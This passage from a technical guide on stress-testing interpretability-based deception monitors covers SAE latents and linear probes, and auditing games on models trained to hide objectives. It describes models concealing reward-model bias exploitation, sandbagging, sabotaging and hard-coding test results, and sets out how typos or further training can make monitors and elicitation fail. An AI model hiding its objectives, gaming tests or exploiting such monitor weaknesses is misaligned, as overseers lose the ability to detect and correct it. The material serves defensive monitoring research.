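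These changes reduced a linear probe's recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate from 97.4 to 85.4 percent. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A language-model judge found that models still understood the intent the same way in 94.6 percent of comparisons between clean and altered prompts, including prompts with much heavier errors.

The probe was fragile because it read only the last token of the user's message. In three models, a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, the change had shrunk to less than 15 percent of its original size. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token did not make it less fragile, but reading more tokens did. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each detector lost.

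| What the detector reads | Loss from a few errors near the end | Loss from errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear probe | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, neural network with a plain average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights for the average | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Averaging over the whole message worked best when there were a few errors and worst when there were many, so a test that used only one pattern of errors could favour the wrong detector.

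Training the single-token probe on messages with typing errors reduced its loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. Appending about 30 tokens of fixed text to the user's message, and reading the activation at the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The model discards the added text before it answers. Unfamiliar text was a bigger problem than typing errors. When David and colleagues tested the detectors on datasets left out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typing errors.

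The study tested neither SAEs nor deception, but its measurements suggest how a latent could fail. If a typo turns the activation in a direction unrelated to the latent, the weighted sum behind the latent is multiplied on average by the cosine of the angle, which leaves 56 to 73 percent of its value. A latent with a sum of 1.0 and an activation threshold of 0.8 would then tend not to activate at that token. A monitor that takes the latent's highest value over a whole response would be much less affected, because the effect fades quickly. Models make few typos in their own answers, so this part of the test matters most for monitors that read users' messages.

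A latent can pass the test by activating on neither version of every lie. The deception latent in the worked example would look stable on false financial statements because it almost never activates on them. The results are therefore informative only for the kinds of lie that the monitor normally catches.

### Other widths, L0 values and seeds

In the fourth test, the operator encodes the same cases with several other SAEs and chooses latents in each by the same rule. Public collections make this feasible for some models. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues had 29 SAEs available, with widths from 65,000 to a million and L0 values from 20 to 200. For most other models, the operator would have to train the extra SAEs, which is expensive.

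Comparing recall across SAEs can help identify the fault. Absorption tends to get worse as width increases and better as L0 rises, so the latent's recall on false financial statements might recover in a narrower or less sparse SAE. A concept that was too rare to get its own latent may have one in a wider SAE. If changing the width, L0 and random seed makes no difference, the concept may be missing from the text used to train all of the SAEs. That would be plausible for misreported agent work if every SAE was trained on web pages.

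These are tendencies, and two faults can cancel out. A wider dictionary might give misreported work its own latent, which then absorbs part of the general deception concept. Repeating the second test with each dictionary would show whether the signal had moved out of the reconstruction error.

If an operator tests 29 dictionaries that perform about equally well and keeps the one with the best score on a small test set, that score will be partly luck. The operator should choose the dictionary using half of the cases and report its recall on the other half.

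Dictionaries can agree and still share a blind spot, because their errors tend to be largest on the same tokens. If they all miss a kind of lie, only the comparison with the probe reveals it.

### A model with a hidden objective

The first four tests require the operator to know which lies to look for. An auditing game like the one on sandbagging doesn't, so it can test whether people pick out the right latents without examples to guide them.

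In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the successful teams could also examine its weights and training data. Auditors used active SAE latents to identify the objective, but they also had other tools and the training data, so the result doesn't measure what SAEs can do alone.

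Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

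In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE in the original game had been trained on the invented documents. The replication used Goodfire's existing SAE, which had not been trained on them and is therefore closer to what an outside auditor would have.

The researchers ranked latents by their total activity at the start of the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One of them, latent 30277, was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places, recommending films or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that had introduced the biases.

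In the original Llama model, latent 30277 responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. An operator searching the labels for "deception" or "hidden goal" probably wouldn't have selected it. The researchers already knew the objective, and they are unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditor who didn't. They don't report how often it was active on exploiting and ordinary responses, so readers can't calculate its recall or false-positive rate.

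SAEs did less well in a larger set of games. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with an automated tool that had the model continue many pieces of raw text. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

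The one exception was a model secretly biased against AI regulation, on which the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and 8 of 16 with one. The active latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

Even a relevant latent didn't always help the auditor. One model wrote programs that hard-coded the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The SAE revealed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An auditing game therefore tests both the auditor and the SAE, so the operator may need to examine a failure more closely before blaming the SAE.

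The game should include harmless models, because otherwise an auditor could be right every time by accusing every model. In the sandbagging game, the auditors initially classified only one of five models correctly and accused all three innocent ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models, but those saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

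To test a monitor that runs continuously, the auditors should also commit to a list of latents and thresholds before anyone reveals the planted behaviour. The operator can then calculate the monitor's recall on responses known to contain that behaviour, which a win or loss in the game doesn't measure.

### Repetition after further training

Replicating the hidden-objective model also showed that a single round of training can make a test result outdated. Before the last round, having the model write the user's next message revealed the objective, as did having it complete a third-person description of the assistant. The last round taught the model to resist questions about its objective. Afterward, both techniques almost always failed, though the training had not targeted either of them.

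In the original game, the same techniques still revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples respectively, so a technique that works on one concealing model may fail on another with the same objective. These techniques rely on the model's text, not its latents. The researchers found latent 30277 in the model after the last round, but they don't report its activity at each stage, so the experiment can't show whether training weakened it.

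The sixth test is to repeat the others whenever the model changes. The operator should first run them with the old latents and thresholds to measure what the deployed monitor would have missed. The operator should then adjust the thresholds or refit the SAE, and run the tests again to see how much recall returns.

Small drops in recall may be due to chance. If recall on one kind of lie is about 80 percent and the operator uses 300 new cases for each test, a difference of up to about 6 percentage points is within the usual margin of error. Using the same 300 cases in both tests reduces this noise, because the operator can count how many lies changed from caught to missed.

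The operator also needs fresh responses from the new model, because the old cases contain lies that an earlier version wrote, and the new version may have learned to lie in a way that the monitor doesn't detect. The labels for these responses need to come from outside the monitor. For instance, the operator can compare an agent's claim that it ran a test with the log of its actions.

### Planted behaviour may be easier to find

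Planting a behaviour in a model gives the operator a known answer to test against, but the training can leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's next-token scores before and after training and lists the tokens that have become more likely. The replicated hidden-objective model had learned to conceal its objective in conversation, but its top tokens, including "chocolate", still related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

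An interpretability tool's success also depends on how the behaviour was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the same tool's success still varied widely.

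Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on responses from the first set. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, led to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models but only 16.3 percent in the new ones. The quirk was just as strong in both, so passing a test on one planted version would have been weak evidence about the others. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the figures may not apply to deception in large models.

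Another approach is to test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) scores a tool by whether it helps predict how a model will behave when someone edits the prompt. An AI investigator searches the model's responses to ordinary prompts for something unexpected, then changes the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

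Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true, with or without an interpretability tool. The tool's score is how much it improves the AUROC of these estimates.

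For each claim, Opus could make five requests to the SAE tool, each showing the 15 most active latents, with their automatic labels, at up to 32 tokens. Over 1,294 claims about Gemma, its AUROC was 0.005 lower with the SAE than without it, which is well within the margin of error. Changing the number of requests or tokens made no real difference, and two other tools that describe activations didn't help either. The result was similar when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

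Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they introduce something out of place. If a model is keeping a secret word, a latent for that word may be active even though the word never appears in the conversation. In a natural case like "randomNum", the cause is in the prompt, so a list of active latents mostly repeats what the reader can already see. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

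This is stronger evidence against using latents to explain an alarm than against using them to raise one. A latent could be active during every lie and still not help predict which edit would stop the lying. The test also excluded tools that change the activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. The closest equivalent test for a monitor would use a collection of natural lies, labeled with evidence from outside the model.

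### A shared blind spot in the reference probe

The comparison with a linear probe works only if the probe can detect the lies that the monitor misses. Suppose the company in the worked example adds a fifth kind of lie, bluffing in a game, and the latent catches 3 percent of the bluffs while the activation probe catches 5 percent. The gap is only two points, so the monitor would pass the first test under the margin set in the table. The operator should therefore treat low recall by both detectors as inconclusive, not as a pass.

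The operator also shouldn't use the probe to decide which transcripts count as lies, for the same reason that flagged episodes can't show recall.

Role-play is one case where many probes fail. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant. This definition is broad, because a model playing a flat-earther isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, though the false answer could still mislead a user.

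At first, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could have told them apart by detecting the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character instruction. Many of the eight existing probes they tested then failed to separate true answers from false ones.

They built three further tests to find out what the probes were tracking instead of truth:

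- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples in the prompt made a false answer more likely than the true one.
- *A character's belief.* The prompt described someone who privately held a false belief, without telling the model to express it.
- *Compliance.* The false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's answer was either "[11]" or "(13)".

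Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. Many had apparently learned to detect disobedience or unlikely text, which usually accompany lies in the training data. A latent chosen by comparing the same honest and dishonest examples could easily have the same fault, and so could a probe on the reconstruction or the error. All the columns in the worked example would then agree because they reflected disobedience or unlikely text instead of deception.

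von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best under role-play. An operator could use similar examples to train the reference probe and add the three tests to the first stress test, with the correct labels fixed in advance by the facts. Passing them would rule out three known shortcuts, but the probe could still depend on another that nobody has tested.
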